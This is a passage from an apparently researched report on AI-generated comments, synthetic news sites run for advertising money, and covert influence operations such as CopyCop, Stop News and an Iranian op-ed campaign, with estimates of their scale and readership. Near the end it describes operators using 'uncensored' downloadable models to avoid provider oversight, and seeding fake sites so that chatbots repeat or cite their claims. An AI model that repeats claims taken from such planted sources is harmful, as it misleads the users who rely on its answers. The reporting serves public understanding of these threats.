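La Cava and colleagues call their estimate very conservative, and it must have missed many machine-written comments, but some of the comments they counted may have been written by humans. The share of flagged comments in the teenagers' community was high throughout the study, which began 11 months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers see these teenagers as early adopters, but detector errors are a simpler explanation for at least some of the flags.

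Two studies have looked for AI-generated comments under news articles in South Korea. Go and colleagues ran their detector on 5.24 million comments posted between January 2023 and August 2024 on Naver, the country's leading news platform, and it flagged 27,029, or about 0.5 per cent. *대규모 언어모델(LLM) 기반 AI 댓글 탐지* ("Detecting AI comments based on large language models") used a different classifier on comments from the 2025 presidential election and flagged between 1.46 and 3.80 per cent.

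The election study treats its figures as a minimum, but false positives could make them too high. Its classifier was more than 99 per cent accurate on test data. If it caught 99 per cent of machine-written comments and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human ones, the true share would be:

(share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

That gives about 0.5 to 2.9 per cent. The Naver figure is even less certain, because a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent could produce all 27,029 flags even if no comments were machine-written. Both detectors may have been more accurate than these calculations assume.

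Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, avoided part of this problem by not labelling individual comments. They scored 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25 and measured how much the average score changed in communities that give practical advice, such as those on law or personal finance. They then subtracted the change in hobby communities, such as knitting or houseplants. If a detector always scores a certain group of writers too high, the error appears in both periods and cancels out.

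They found no extra rise in machine-written comments in the advice communities. With Binoculars, the better of their two detectors for comments, the estimated share fell by 0.5 percentage points relative to the hobby communities (95 per cent confidence interval: a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 2.2). This is fairly good evidence against a large difference between the two groups. The estimate would also be about zero if the share had risen by ten points in both groups, so it doesn't show that machine-written comments were rare.

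Ibrahim and Zaki also tested how well their detectors could identify comments known to be generated. They measured the chance that a detector would give a random generated comment a more machine-like score than a random human one; guessing would give 50 per cent. For Fast-DetectGPT, the result was 79 per cent with GPT-4o but only 55 per cent with GLM-5.2, a model from 2026. For Binoculars, the results were 94 and 70 per cent. A rise in comments from the newer model could therefore have gone largely unnoticed. These results also cast some doubt on La Cava and colleagues' estimate, which relied on Fast-DetectGPT, although they examined longer comments, which are easier to classify.

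Machine-written comments were probably a small minority on the large platforms these researchers examined, but the evidence is too weak to give a reliable percentage. It is also little help in judging synthetic news sites, where an operator may have written every comment. Covert campaigns also post generated comments under real articles, and an average over millions of comments can hide a campaign that targets only a few stories.

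### Do comments change what readers believe?

An operator can also fake the number of likes, shares and comments. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) tested whether these counts make a headline more believable. In the study, 1,000 people each saw 21 political headlines, and the counts beside each headline were randomly absent, low, medium or high. Participants rated every headline from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how likely they would be to share it.

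The numbers had no significant effect on either rating. With more than 5,000 ratings at each level, the experiment would very probably have detected a large effect. Hoq and colleagues suggest that likes and shares may have seemed arbitrary outside a familiar platform. Participants also had to read every headline, so the experiment couldn't show whether high numbers attract attention to a story. They saw how many comments each story had, but not the comments themselves.

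The words of the comments may matter more. In *Forewarned Is Not Forearmed* (Go, Potter and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 American adults read news articles on a site resembling Reddit. The comments came from people, from AI systems working separately, or from AI agents that planned together and divided roles. In three of the six experimental conditions, the site labelled comments "Likely AI-generated" when a detector had flagged them.

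Coordination did not make the AI comments more persuasive on average, but the coordinated comments won over a disproportionate number of readers who had initially disagreed. They also reduced the diversity of readers' opinions by 12 per cent. The finding about readers who initially disagreed is less certain than the average result because it concerns only part of the sample.

The labels made the comments less believable but did not reliably reduce their influence on opinions. A reader can apparently suspect that a machine wrote a comment and still be persuaded by its argument. That can be reasonable, since an argument may be good whoever wrote it. But a reader can't learn from a label on one comment that the apparent agreement among twenty commenters is fake.

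This experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a full synthetic news site on readers. It combined articles with generated comments, but on a discussion platform rather than on the site of an invented newspaper with invented reporters. No published experiment appears to have combined all these parts, so it is unknown whether comments make a fake outlet more convincing, or whether visitors who already trust the articles read the comments.

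## Synthetic news sites run for money: how many, by whom, and who reads them

Most synthetic news sites that investigators have found exist to earn money, usually from advertising. There are many thousands of them. In France, where the evidence is best, a few hundred operators run most of the known sites. More than a third of French people visit at least one such site each month, but they don't stay long.

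### Two counts

Sadeghi and Arvanitis (2023) made NewsGuard's first count of AI-generated news sites in April 2023, published as *Rise of the Newsbots*. They searched for phrases that chatbots produce when they refuse or fail, such as "as an AI language model", and found 49 sites in seven languages. One headline on CountyLocalNews.com began "Death News : Sorry, I cannot fulfill this prompt". They then checked other articles on each site, partly with the detector GPTZero, to confirm that AI had written most of the content.

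All 49 sites had published at least one of these messages. The search would have missed any site whose operator checked the articles and deleted them, so the true number at the time was probably much higher.

*Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) gives NewsGuard's total as 1,121 in November 2024. By March 2026 the total was 3,006, and NewsGuard put the growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month, though the average between those two dates was only about 118. Operators may well be launching sites faster than before, but NewsGuard now also uses Pangram's detector to find them, and a better search would find more sites even if nobody launched new ones.

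*He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, July 2026) reports a later NewsGuard total of 3,749. At 300 to 500 new sites a month, the total should have been between about 4,200 and 5,000 by then. Perhaps the figure was a month or two old, or growth had slowed.

The other large count comes from Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French technology news site Next. In early 2024, he began getting Google email alerts that linked to news sites he had never heard of, and he discovered that their journalists didn't exist. He had listed about 75 sites by that May and 4,000 by July 2025, according to Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*. A year later he had more than 15,000 in French alone. He has also found about 1,500 in English, over 200 in German and 130 in Spanish.

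| Date | NewsGuard, all languages | Manach, mostly French |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 49 | |
| May 2024 | | About 75 |
| November 2024 | 1,121 | |
| December 2024 | | Over 500 |
| February 2025 | | 1,000 |
| July 2025 | | Over 4,000 |
| December 2025 | | Over 8,800 |
| March 2026 | 3,006 | |
| July 2026 | 3,749 | Over 15,000 |

### Why the totals differ

Manach's French list is about four times as long as NewsGuard's list for 16 languages. NewsGuard has found only a small part of what exists, unless most of Manach's sites would not meet its definition.

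*Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l’IA* (2025), from GESTE, a trade association of French online publishers, describes the sites as ones whose content AI writes wholly or partly. This definition is somewhat looser than NewsGuard's, which requires a "substantial portion" of the content to be written by AI.

NewsGuard's own definition also varies. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, reports the same total of 3,006 sites but adds a fourth criterion to the three in NewsGuard's March 2026 announcement. It requires strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. It is unclear whether the analysts would count a site that meets the other three criteria but whose owner carefully checks every machine-written article.

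The two searches also work differently. NewsGuard starts with a detector, while Manach has never used one because he thinks they produce too many false positives and false negatives. He relies instead on signs such as how much an author publishes and who owns the web address. His approach can lead from one site to the rest of its owner's network, which may be partly why his list grew so quickly.

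Neither count seems to have a rule for handling sites that have closed. If closed sites stay on the lists, the totals include every site the investigators have ever found and could be well above the number operating now. NewsGuard also links 358 of the sites it counts, about 12 per cent, to a pro-Russian influence operation, so its total isn't limited to sites run for money.

The number of operators is probably more informative than the number of sites, because adding a site costs so little. According to Manach, fewer than 300 publishers launched more than 75 per cent of the sites on his list. Most are individuals or tiny companies, and many specialise in search engine optimisation (getting pages to rank well on Google). About 100 run more than 20 sites each, and at least one apparently runs more than 10,000, mainly to create links. If those 10,000 are all on the list, that operator accounts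 for up to two thirds of it.

The number of sites is also a poor guide to what people read. O'Connor writes that a site claiming to cover local news is more likely than not to be fake, but readers don't pick sites at random, so this isn't their chance of landing on a fake one.

### How a site earns money

These sites use software to take articles from real outlets and translate or paraphrase them, which makes the copying harder to prove. More than 40 French media organisations took legal action against one site that, according to Manach, was plagiarising about 6,000 articles a day.

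New sites usually rank badly in search results, so many operators seek visitors through Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles that appears on people's phones without a search. Manach says that in the summer of 2025 nearly 20 per cent of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most were AI-generated. He has seen a single byline on 500 articles in a day, including several versions of the same story, any of which Discover might recommend.

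Google told 404 Media that it tries to deal with spam on Google News but doesn't focus on whether a person or an AI wrote an article (*Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*).

These sites make money from visitors through programmatic advertising, in which software fills ad spaces automatically. Advertisers often don't know which sites their ads appear on. In October 2025 a site called News 24 falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its sponsorship of the Super Bowl over the choice of the singer Bad Bunny. Coca-Cola wasn't a sponsor. NewsGuard found ads for Expedia, AT&T and YouTube, among others, beside the story.

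An operator's profit on an article is roughly:

profit = page views × ads per page × price per ad view − cost of the article

Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that the operators of a network called AutoBait spent less than $2.25 on each article page. If such a page had five ads that each earned $2 per thousand views (hypothetical figures), it would earn one cent per view and recover its cost within 225 views. Brewster estimated that each Buckeye State Press article cost a fifth of a cent, so at the same rate one view would pay for five articles.

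An operator can therefore profit from a few articles that do well, even if nobody reads the thousands of others, so the number of articles or sites is a very poor measure of audience size.

DoubleVerify, a firm that checks online advertising, uncovered AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites that looked independent but ran on the same automated system. Tom's Guide's *The internet is dying* reports that the network had generated tens of millions of ad views. At the hypothetical price above, 50 million ad views would be worth $100,000, which is a decent income for a small team but modest for 200 sites.

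Some operators claim to earn far more. Manach says two publishers made over $2 million in three months from one English-language site on Discover. In his account, readers spent a long time on the site's deceptive articles because they were scrutinising them and writing complaints, and Google's software treated the extra time as a sign of interest. An unusually successful site could earn that much, but Manach puts typical successes at hundreds or thousands of dollars a day.

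Besides running ads, operators sell links, which raise the customer's site in search results, and some sell mentions that they hope chatbots will pick up. Chapin had a similar plan for his 17 sites. Other sites charge people to publish articles.

### Buying an audience

An operator can also buy a site that already ranks well. Nebojša Vujinović, who runs a clickbait business, says in WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business* that he began buying established websites because starting from nothing was so much work. An old web address keeps some of the links and search ranking that its previous owner earned.

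Brown Brothers Media, the company owned by three Australian brothers that uses invented authors, does this with whole publications. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company chooses outlets with an established subject, such as space travel, parenting or business news, and publishes many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across its network. Former insiders told Dupré and Christian that the company dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted AI.

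*Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Dupré, 2026) lists the titles that Futurism has linked to the network. Regular readers of one of these publications would have had little reason to notice its sale, since the name and address stayed the same.

Britain has a similar case. Press Gazette reported in February 2026 that Clickout Media, a search optimisation agency, had taken over the gaming sites The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider. The agency is believed to have dismissed up to 20 staff. AI-written stories about casinos began to appear soon afterwards, credited to invented writers with fake pictures and biographies.

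### Eleven county newspapers

Some commercial sites don't depend on ads. Nota, an American company that sells AI tools to newsrooms, launched 11 local news sites in September 2025 and ran no ads on them. Nota said the sites would serve counties without enough local news. But Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* reports that several of the counties weren't on the list of news deserts Nota said it had used. Jorge Rodríguez, one of the two part-time editors, understood the sites to be a "digital brochure" for Nota's software.

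Poynter (2026) found more than 70 stories on these sites that used the work of 53 journalists at 29 outlets without credit. Some of the outlets belonged to Nota's customers. One story announced that Utah's legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care, two years after the bill passed. Another, copied from *The Kansas City Star*, explained why "The Star" wasn't naming some students but didn't mention the newspaper anywhere else.

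The editors' workloads help explain the copying. Dulce Ramos, who worked on the sites until December, used official websites and recordings of public meetings and wrote 10 to 15 stories a week. Rodríguez said the target was 10 to 15 stories a day. He found he couldn't meet it with normal reporting, so he searched for the county's name, put local outlets' articles through Nota's software and published the results under his own byline.

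Nota's chief executive, Josh Brandau, had said a story cost less than $10 to produce. Rodríguez was earning $30 an hour by the end, so $10 would have paid for 20 minutes of his time. Tom Lappas publishes one of the copied papers, the *Henrico Citizen* in Virginia. He told Poynter that a properly reported and checked article can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

Lappas's complaints reached Nota through Axios on 27 March 2026, and by 31 March all 11 sites were offline.

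### The wrong Enfield, and people who don't exist

The operators of some British sites seem to do even less checking. London News North put a school in the wrong Enfield after apparently copying the Connecticut daily *Greenwich Time*. According to Tameez, it is one of a group of sites that make such mistakes.

North London News has a very similar name, but no evidence links the two sites. Tobitt, in *London news website publishes misleading ‘AI-generated fiction’*, found that North London News rewrote stories from real local papers and added people who don't appear to exist. A report on a housing plan in East Finchley quoted the chair of an invented residents' association. Another story credited details to "Jane Doe of Barnet Times". Several articles had the subheading "Inverted Pyramid Structure", the term for putting the most important facts first. It probably came from the operator's instructions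 to the model.

These additions do more harm than copying alone. The council and the housing plan were real, so a resident who recognised them might reasonably have believed the quotations too. Cracknell, who edits the nearby *Enfield Dispatch*, complains in *How AI is polluting the internet* that the site also invented councillors and organisations.

### Disclosure and the operators' defence

In 2023, Sadeghi and Arvanitis emailed the 29 sites that gave contact details, and only two confirmed using AI. One respondent said the site's articles were entirely fact-checked but wouldn't explain how it used AI. Some operators are now much more open about using AI.

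Prism News, the start-up behind the story about Jonah Ezell's chicken farm, has outside investors and four people in Tel Aviv. Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* reports that a small "AI" mark beside each invented reporter's name links to the company's disclosure page. This disclosure makes Prism more honest than the South Florida Standard or North London News.

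Spin Class found no AI marks on Prism's social media accounts, where many people would first see a story. One of the personas, "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", wrote about a measles outbreak, and an AI mark doesn't make it obvious that her PhD is invented too. Prism also publishes what it calls a tailored magazine for current and former employees of KPMG, the accounting firm, and a reader who understood the AI mark could still be wrong about who was behind it. KPMG told Spin Class that it had no commercial relationship with Prism and hadn't known about the site.

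Daniel Koren, who runs partnerships at Prism, denies that the company copies articles. He says its software collects facts from several independent sources and writes a completely new article, often from a different angle. This is a reasonable defence for widely reported news, since human journalists also build on each other's reporting.

It works less well when only one outlet has done the reporting. Allan Leibowitz, who runs digitalDrummer, a site about electronic drums, found that Prism had published articles corresponding to eight of the site's ten stories over about five weeks. Those stories included original interviews and laboratory-style tests that manufacturers generally don't publish. One Prism article used an outdated version of his measurements and drew conclusions that he hadn't. Koren then emailed Leibowitz and suggested he share it with his readers.

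Combining sources can also cause harm. Interlochen Public Radio had interviewed the parent of a teenager who was attacked at a residential facility, and withheld the teenager's name. Prism's version included the name. Maxwell Howard, the station's reporter, guesses that the software found it in public records. Prism removed it after the station complained. Koren says that the company corrects mistakes when it learns of them and that each fix can become a permanent improvement. In this case, the company learned of the mistake from the newsroom whose story it had used.

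Brandau defended Nota by saying that its sites were experiments never meant for the public, and that contractors had broken its editorial standards. The first claim is hard to believe, because Nota had issued a press release with all 11 addresses and one site asked readers for $5 a month, although Brandau says no money came in. As for the editorial standards, Rodríguez said that Nota had no written rules and never told him not to use local news stories.

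Plymleaks, a site in Plymouth, offered a bolder defence. After the city council concluded that the site's two reporters were AI personas, one of them, "George Granton", replied in an article that pseudonyms don't change "whether the facts we report are accurate". That is true, but readers have to take the facts on trust, and it is harder to hold an invented reporter responsible for errors.

### Claimed readers and measured readers

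Operators' own traffic figures vary enormously, and each operator had a reason to give a high or low one.

| Sites | Reported audience | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brown Brothers Media | Over 50 million page views a month (2025) | The company's claim |
| Prism News | Very little traffic on most sites (2026) | The company's claim |
| Nota's 11 sites | Three to nine views per story (2026) | The chief executive's claim |
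| North London News | About 960 Facebook followers | Public count, not a measure of readers |
| 186 French sites | 15.7 million visitors a month (October 2025) | Measured on a panel |
| 232 French sites | 23 million visitors a month (April 2026) | Measured on a panel |

Brown Brothers Media gave its audience figure when it announced that it had bought another publication, and a large number made the company look successful. Dupré and Christian note that outsiders have trouble verifying such numbers. The figure could be right, but it isn't reliable enough to treat as a measurement.

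Prism and Nota gave low figures when journalists were asking about the harm they had done. Koren said many of Prism's sites had virtually no readers because Google hadn't indexed them yet. But this was also awkward for a start-up with investors to admit, which makes it easier to believe. Brandau's figure is less certain, though it fits sites that hardly anybody seems to have noticed for six months.

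The measured figures come from Médiamétrie, a French audience research company that automatically records the browsing of nearly 20,000 panel members. Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, began with 251 sites from Manach's list that had been among the 1,000 sites Discover recommended most. Panel members visited 186 of them between January and October 2025. In October the sites had 15.7 million visitors, or 24.5 per cent of the French population. Combined, they would be France's eighth-largest news site.

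A "visitor" here is anyone who opened at least one page during the month. On an average day the sites had 1.7 million visitors, under 3 per cent of the population. Those visitors each viewed about three pages and spent a total of 75 seconds on the sites, while visitors to ordinary news sites viewed ten pages and spent over 11 minutes. Multiplying visitors by time spent shows that the AI-generated sites received about 1 per cent as much reading time as ordinary news sites.

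The audience was also concentrated. One publisher's sites reached 7.3 million people, nearly half of the total, while 87 per cent of the sites had fewer than 250,000 visitors each. All these sites together ranked only eighth by Médiamétrie's monthly measure. Manach's claim that a single operator reached more people than all the main French media therefore can't be right for a whole month by that measure, but it could be true of Discover on a particular day.

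By April 2026 monthly visitors had risen to 23 million, according to GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026). The association describes this as nearly 40 per cent of French people, though it is closer to 36 per cent if the population is the same as in the October calculation. Some of the increase may come from a change in the sample, which now also included sites recommended by Microsoft's news portal, MSN. But the monthly figure had stayed between about 14 and 16 million through most of 2025, so an increase this large is probably at least partly real.

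Both measurements covered sites that a large platform had already recommended, which made up less than 3 per cent of Manach's list at the time. The average site on the full list almost certainly has a far smaller audience. France may also be unusual, and no comparable measurement seems to exist for English-language sites.

In October 2025, 74 per cent of daily visitors to synthetic news sites were 50 or over, compared with 64 per cent for ordinary news sites. Eighty-four per cent also visited an ordinary news site on the same day, compared with 36 per cent of internet users in general, so most of them use synthetic sites in addition to ordinary news.

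More than three quarters of visits in October followed a visit to a Google service. Médiamétrie recorded which site people had visited just before, not which link they clicked, so the figure only approximates how many visitors Google sent. By April 2026, Google's share had fallen to just over 60 per cent, while the share for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had risen from 10 to 17 per cent. A change in Google's recommendations could still remove much of the audience, though operators seem to be finding other ways to reach people.

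This evidence doesn't show whether visitors believed what they read. They spent less than half as long on each page as visitors to ordinary news sites did, perhaps because they realized the article wasn't genuine, or because it was a short rewrite and they quickly learned all they wanted to know. Either way, they had already seen some of the ads, so an operator who depends on advertising has little reason to find out why they left so soon.

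## Synthetic news sites run for political influence

An operator who wants to weaken support for Ukraine or help a candidate win, unlike one who earns money from ads, needs some readers to believe what the site publishes. Language models have made it much cheaper to write articles, translate them and invent people to sign them. Finding readers is still hard, and most of the campaigns investigators have measured had tiny audiences. Those that spread further mostly got their material into real news outlets. Some operators now seem to be writing for chatbots.

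OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations since early 2024. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and describes where an operation's material travelled, not how many people saw it. A Category 2 operation posts on several platforms without reaching any real community. In Category 3, some real people have begun to engage with it. In Category 4, its material has appeared in established media, and in Category 5, a prominent person, such as a politician, has responded to it.

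### Stop News

In 2024 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that were writing for websites posing as news outlets in Britain and Africa. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes how the operators generated long articles in English and French for the sites, and short comments for accounts on X.

Much of this material had nothing to do with politics. The site Britishtalks seems to have published only British news, sport and culture, while Euronewstop mixed such stories with criticism of Ukraine and of Britain's support for it. The French articles often covered West African music. Perhaps the operators hoped that harmless stories would make the political ones more credible. Bengani suspected that the data stories on pink slime sites served the same purpose.

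The same accounts also wrote replies to customer reviews for businesses around St Petersburg. OpenAI thinks a marketing company was probably running the operation alongside its ordinary advertising work.

Most of the X accounts had fewer than 100 followers. OpenAI still put the operation in Category 3, because a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and other organisations had apparently announced "information partnerships" with the fake outlets on their own websites. These announcements were the best evidence that anybody took the outlets seriously. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category 2, because VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, and other researchers had found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had probably exploited technical flaws in the organisations' websites to add the announcements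 without the administrators' knowledge.

By then the operation had returned and was making short videos. An operator would give ChatGPT a long Russian text and ask it to write a video script and translate the script into French. An AI-generated newsreader, made with another company's software, then presented the news on TikTok and YouTube. One caption contained a French grammatical error that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so it seems nobody who knew French well had checked the video.

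The videos had a larger audience than the outlet's X account, which had 172 followers in August 2025 and had never received more than four retweets on a post. The TikTok videos had between 87 and 63,300 views each. On YouTube, 50 videos had about 255,000 views in total. OpenAI found no evidence that other people had re-shared the videos or that any news outlet had cited them.

### CopyCop

OpenAI could interrupt Stop News by closing the operation's accounts, but it can't do the same to CopyCop (also known as Storm-1516), a much larger Russian network that apparently runs its own language models.

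The security firm Recorded Future attributes CopyCop to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin’s trolls return with AI-powered media fakes* (2025). Dougan has denied involvement.

The network's early sites mostly covered American, British and French domestic news, but also ran pro-Russian coverage of the war in Ukraine. Recorded Future (2024) found that one of them, New York News Daily, had cited the Russian state news agencies RIA Novosti or TASS in more than 300 articles. A reader who came for a local crime story would have found these articles alongside it.

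By June 2024 CopyCop had added 120 sites, which took articles from Russian state media and from conservative American outlets such as Breitbart and the *New York Post*. Recorded Future's report that month counted more than 1,000 author profiles on these sites, or over eight invented reporters per site. Writing that many biographies by hand would have been tedious, but a language model can produce them with almost no effort.

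The network then grew faster. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* reports more than 300 new sites since early 2025. Apostol (2025), in *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025*, breaks this down into 94 sites aimed at Germany and at least 200 later ones aimed at the United States, France, Canada and Armenia. The total includes some sites that pose as political parties or fact-checking organisations rather than news outlets.

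CopyCop probably writes its articles with two versions of Llama 3 8B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, both versions are "uncensored", meaning that somebody has altered them to rarely refuse requests. The model is small enough to run on one well-equipped computer, and switching to it means that no AI company can see what the operators are writing or cut them off. The switch is not a great technical achievement, since CounterCloud's maker moved to a downloadable model in only two weeks in 2023.

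The public evidence is skewed because OpenAI can report in detail only on operators who use its own models. These operators may be less careful or less skilled than those who run a model privately.

Recorded Future describes CopyCop's methods as "broadly unchanged" despite the new models, with only marginal improvements. Recorded Future's counts measure how much the operators built, not how many people visited.

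### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly, a site linked to Dougan that posed as a Washington newspaper, was publishing propaganda before it adopted a language model, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure what AI changed. *Generative propaganda* (2025), by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus*, compared the site's articles from before and after September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' stories.

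After the site began using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed people articles from both periods and found that the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

The survey is good evidence about quality, since the same kinds of readers judged articles from both periods. The increase in output is harder to attribute to AI, because the study follows a single site, and output might have risen anyway if the site's operators had also received more money or staff that September. Still, language models speed up the work of rewriting articles, so AI was probably responsible for much of the increase.

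DCWeekly had its best-known success that autumn with a false story that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million. Members of the US Congress repeated it during the debate over aid to Ukraine. AI's contribution may have been the hundreds of ordinary articles around the story, which made the site look like a working newspaper. A person could have invented the yacht story without a language model.

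### How persuasive is the text itself?

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested persuasion more directly in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, also in PNAS Nexus. They took six articles from real covert campaigns from Russia or Iran and reduced each to a central claim. They then had GPT-3 write new articles making the same claims, giving it a sentence or two from the original article and three unrelated propaganda pieces as examples of style.

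More than 8,000 American adults took part. Among people who had not read an article on a subject, 24.4 per cent agreed with the article's claim. Agreement was 47.4 per cent among those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent among those who had read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about 83 per cent of the 23.0-point rise from the originals.

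Some of GPT-3's articles strayed from the point. When a person removed those or improved the instructions, GPT-3's articles became about as persuasive as the originals. A newer model would probably need less human help, since GPT-3 was already old when the study appeared.

These effects are large, but the participants had to read the articles, and many of the claims were about subjects on which most Americans have no firm view. People scrolling past the same article on a phone would probably change their minds much less. The participants also gave their opinions immediately after reading, so the experiment didn't measure whether the effect lasted.

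Even an effect of that size matters little if few people read the articles. If all 172 followers of Stop News's X account had read an article and responded like Goldstein and colleagues' participants, about 33 more of them would have agreed with it.

### Ervin Hoskins and the real outlets

Influence operations can get around this problem by publishing in outlets that already have readers. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts in Iran that had used ChatGPT to get nearly 100 articles into real publications under seven invented names. An earlier Iranian operation had relied on its own outlets. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes articles on five websites and comments from more than a dozen fake personas on X.

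The newer campaign worked much like Margaux Blanchard's, but with a political aim. Operators instructed ChatGPT in Persian to polish an English article about the war between the United States and Iran, adapt it to a publication's submission rules, and write the email to the editor. The articles that OpenAI identified appeared between July 2025 and October 2026.

These articles may not count as machine-written. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) describes the operators using the chatbot to improve long articles, so a person may have written some of the first drafts.

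*Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the affair, describes how one persona, Ervin Hoskins, appeared in the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly in a Florida county of about 15,000 people. The paper ran a Hoskins column on the war in September 2026, with an AI-generated portrait. The column came from PeaceVoice, a small Oregon organisation that distributes opinion pieces and had been sending them to the paper for years.

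The *Star*'s publisher, David Adlerstein, rarely uses PeaceVoice columns because his readers are mostly conservative. He chose this one because he found it thought-provoking and not a harsh attack on President Trump. He saw no need to check who Hoskins was because of his long relationship with PeaceVoice. A moderate tone may have helped get articles published elsewhere too. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) notes that the arguments were often nuanced, and that one Hoskins article criticised an Israeli minister while supporting Israel's security.

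Middle East Monitor, a London-based site with nearly two million Facebook followers, published at least 21 articles by four of the personas. Hoskins also posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site. Anyone can sign up there and staff don't review posts before publication, so a post there is much weaker evidence that the campaign could fool editors than an article in Middle East Monitor is. Antoniuk reports roughly a dozen outlets and Сизов at least 20, perhaps because they count republished articles differently.

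Nobody has established who ran the campaign. OpenAI thinks it looks like the work of a company for hire, but could not identify one. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one of the seven names, Michael Harrison, had already become public in March, when Meta shut down an Iranian campaign. The articles kept appearing for seven months after that.

The operators also generated batches of social media comments. Some promoted the planted articles, and others attacked Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government. Few people viewed, liked or answered the comments. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2, although the same people generated both with the same chatbot.

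The better rating doesn't necessarily mean more readers. The most popular Stop News video had more than four times as many views as the *Star*'s entire county has people, and not all of Middle East Monitor's two million followers read Hoskins. But the planted articles appeared to have an editor's approval, which view counts don't measure.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the researchers behind the DCWeekly study, argues in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He says an Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve this a few years earlier. That seems right for the English prose, but Adlerstein's account suggests that a trusted intermediary, which ChatGPT didn't provide, mattered at least as much.

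### The Kalamazoo Beacon and its sister sites

Covert sites can also be run from inside the country they target. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, ten websites posing as local news outlets each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. The security firm VisionHeight identified them as part of a group of 37 sites, which also backed candidates for state and local office. Most of these candidates were Democrats, but some were running for non-partisan posts, such as judgeships.

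The Kalamazoo Beacon was typical of the ten. It said it covered Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but Huo found that it had published just 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann.

It is unclear who ran the sites. One of them promoted JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona Democrat, who said she was not behind the sites and did not know who was. The House Democrats' campaign committee also denied involvement. McCann and several political groups that support Democrats did not respond to Huo's questions.

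Whether they used AI is also uncertain. An operator could easily have generated the Beacon's 16 stories about one politician with a language model, but a person could also have written them in a couple of weeks. The site fits the definition of a pink slime site either way. Calling it a synthetic news site would require evidence that AI wrote the articles.

AI certainly helped distribute them. Less than two weeks before the election, Huo asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. The answer listed McCann first, described his published plan as the most detailed, and linked to the Beacon. Google's products did not promote the sites.

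The answer could have been true, since McCann may well have had the most detailed plan. The problem is that a voter would have taken the source for a local newspaper.

### Writing for chatbots

A site can influence a chatbot through its training data or through web search. If an AI company trains a model on the site's articles, the articles can slightly change the probabilities the model assigns to words. This is slow, and outsiders can rarely confirm that it has happened. Many chatbots also search the web to answer a question and pass the text of the pages they find to the model, which summarises it. An article on a site that nobody visits can therefore end up in an answer within days of publication.

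The Beacon's operators seem to have built it with software in mind. Its source code, which search programs read but visitors almost never see, labelled its stories as "news articles". The label doesn't prove that the operators were targeting chatbots, because ordinary search engines also use such labels and many websites include them.

Dougan was more explicit, saying at a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Werdmuller suspected The Editorial of a similar plan, though with much less evidence.

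Some evidence suggests this can work. In 2024, when Dougan's network had 167 sites posing as local news outlets, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time and sometimes cited the fake sites.

More recent results are better. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots did surprisingly well. The AI summaries above search results were less reliable, depending on the product. This test and the earlier one used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much chatbots improved.

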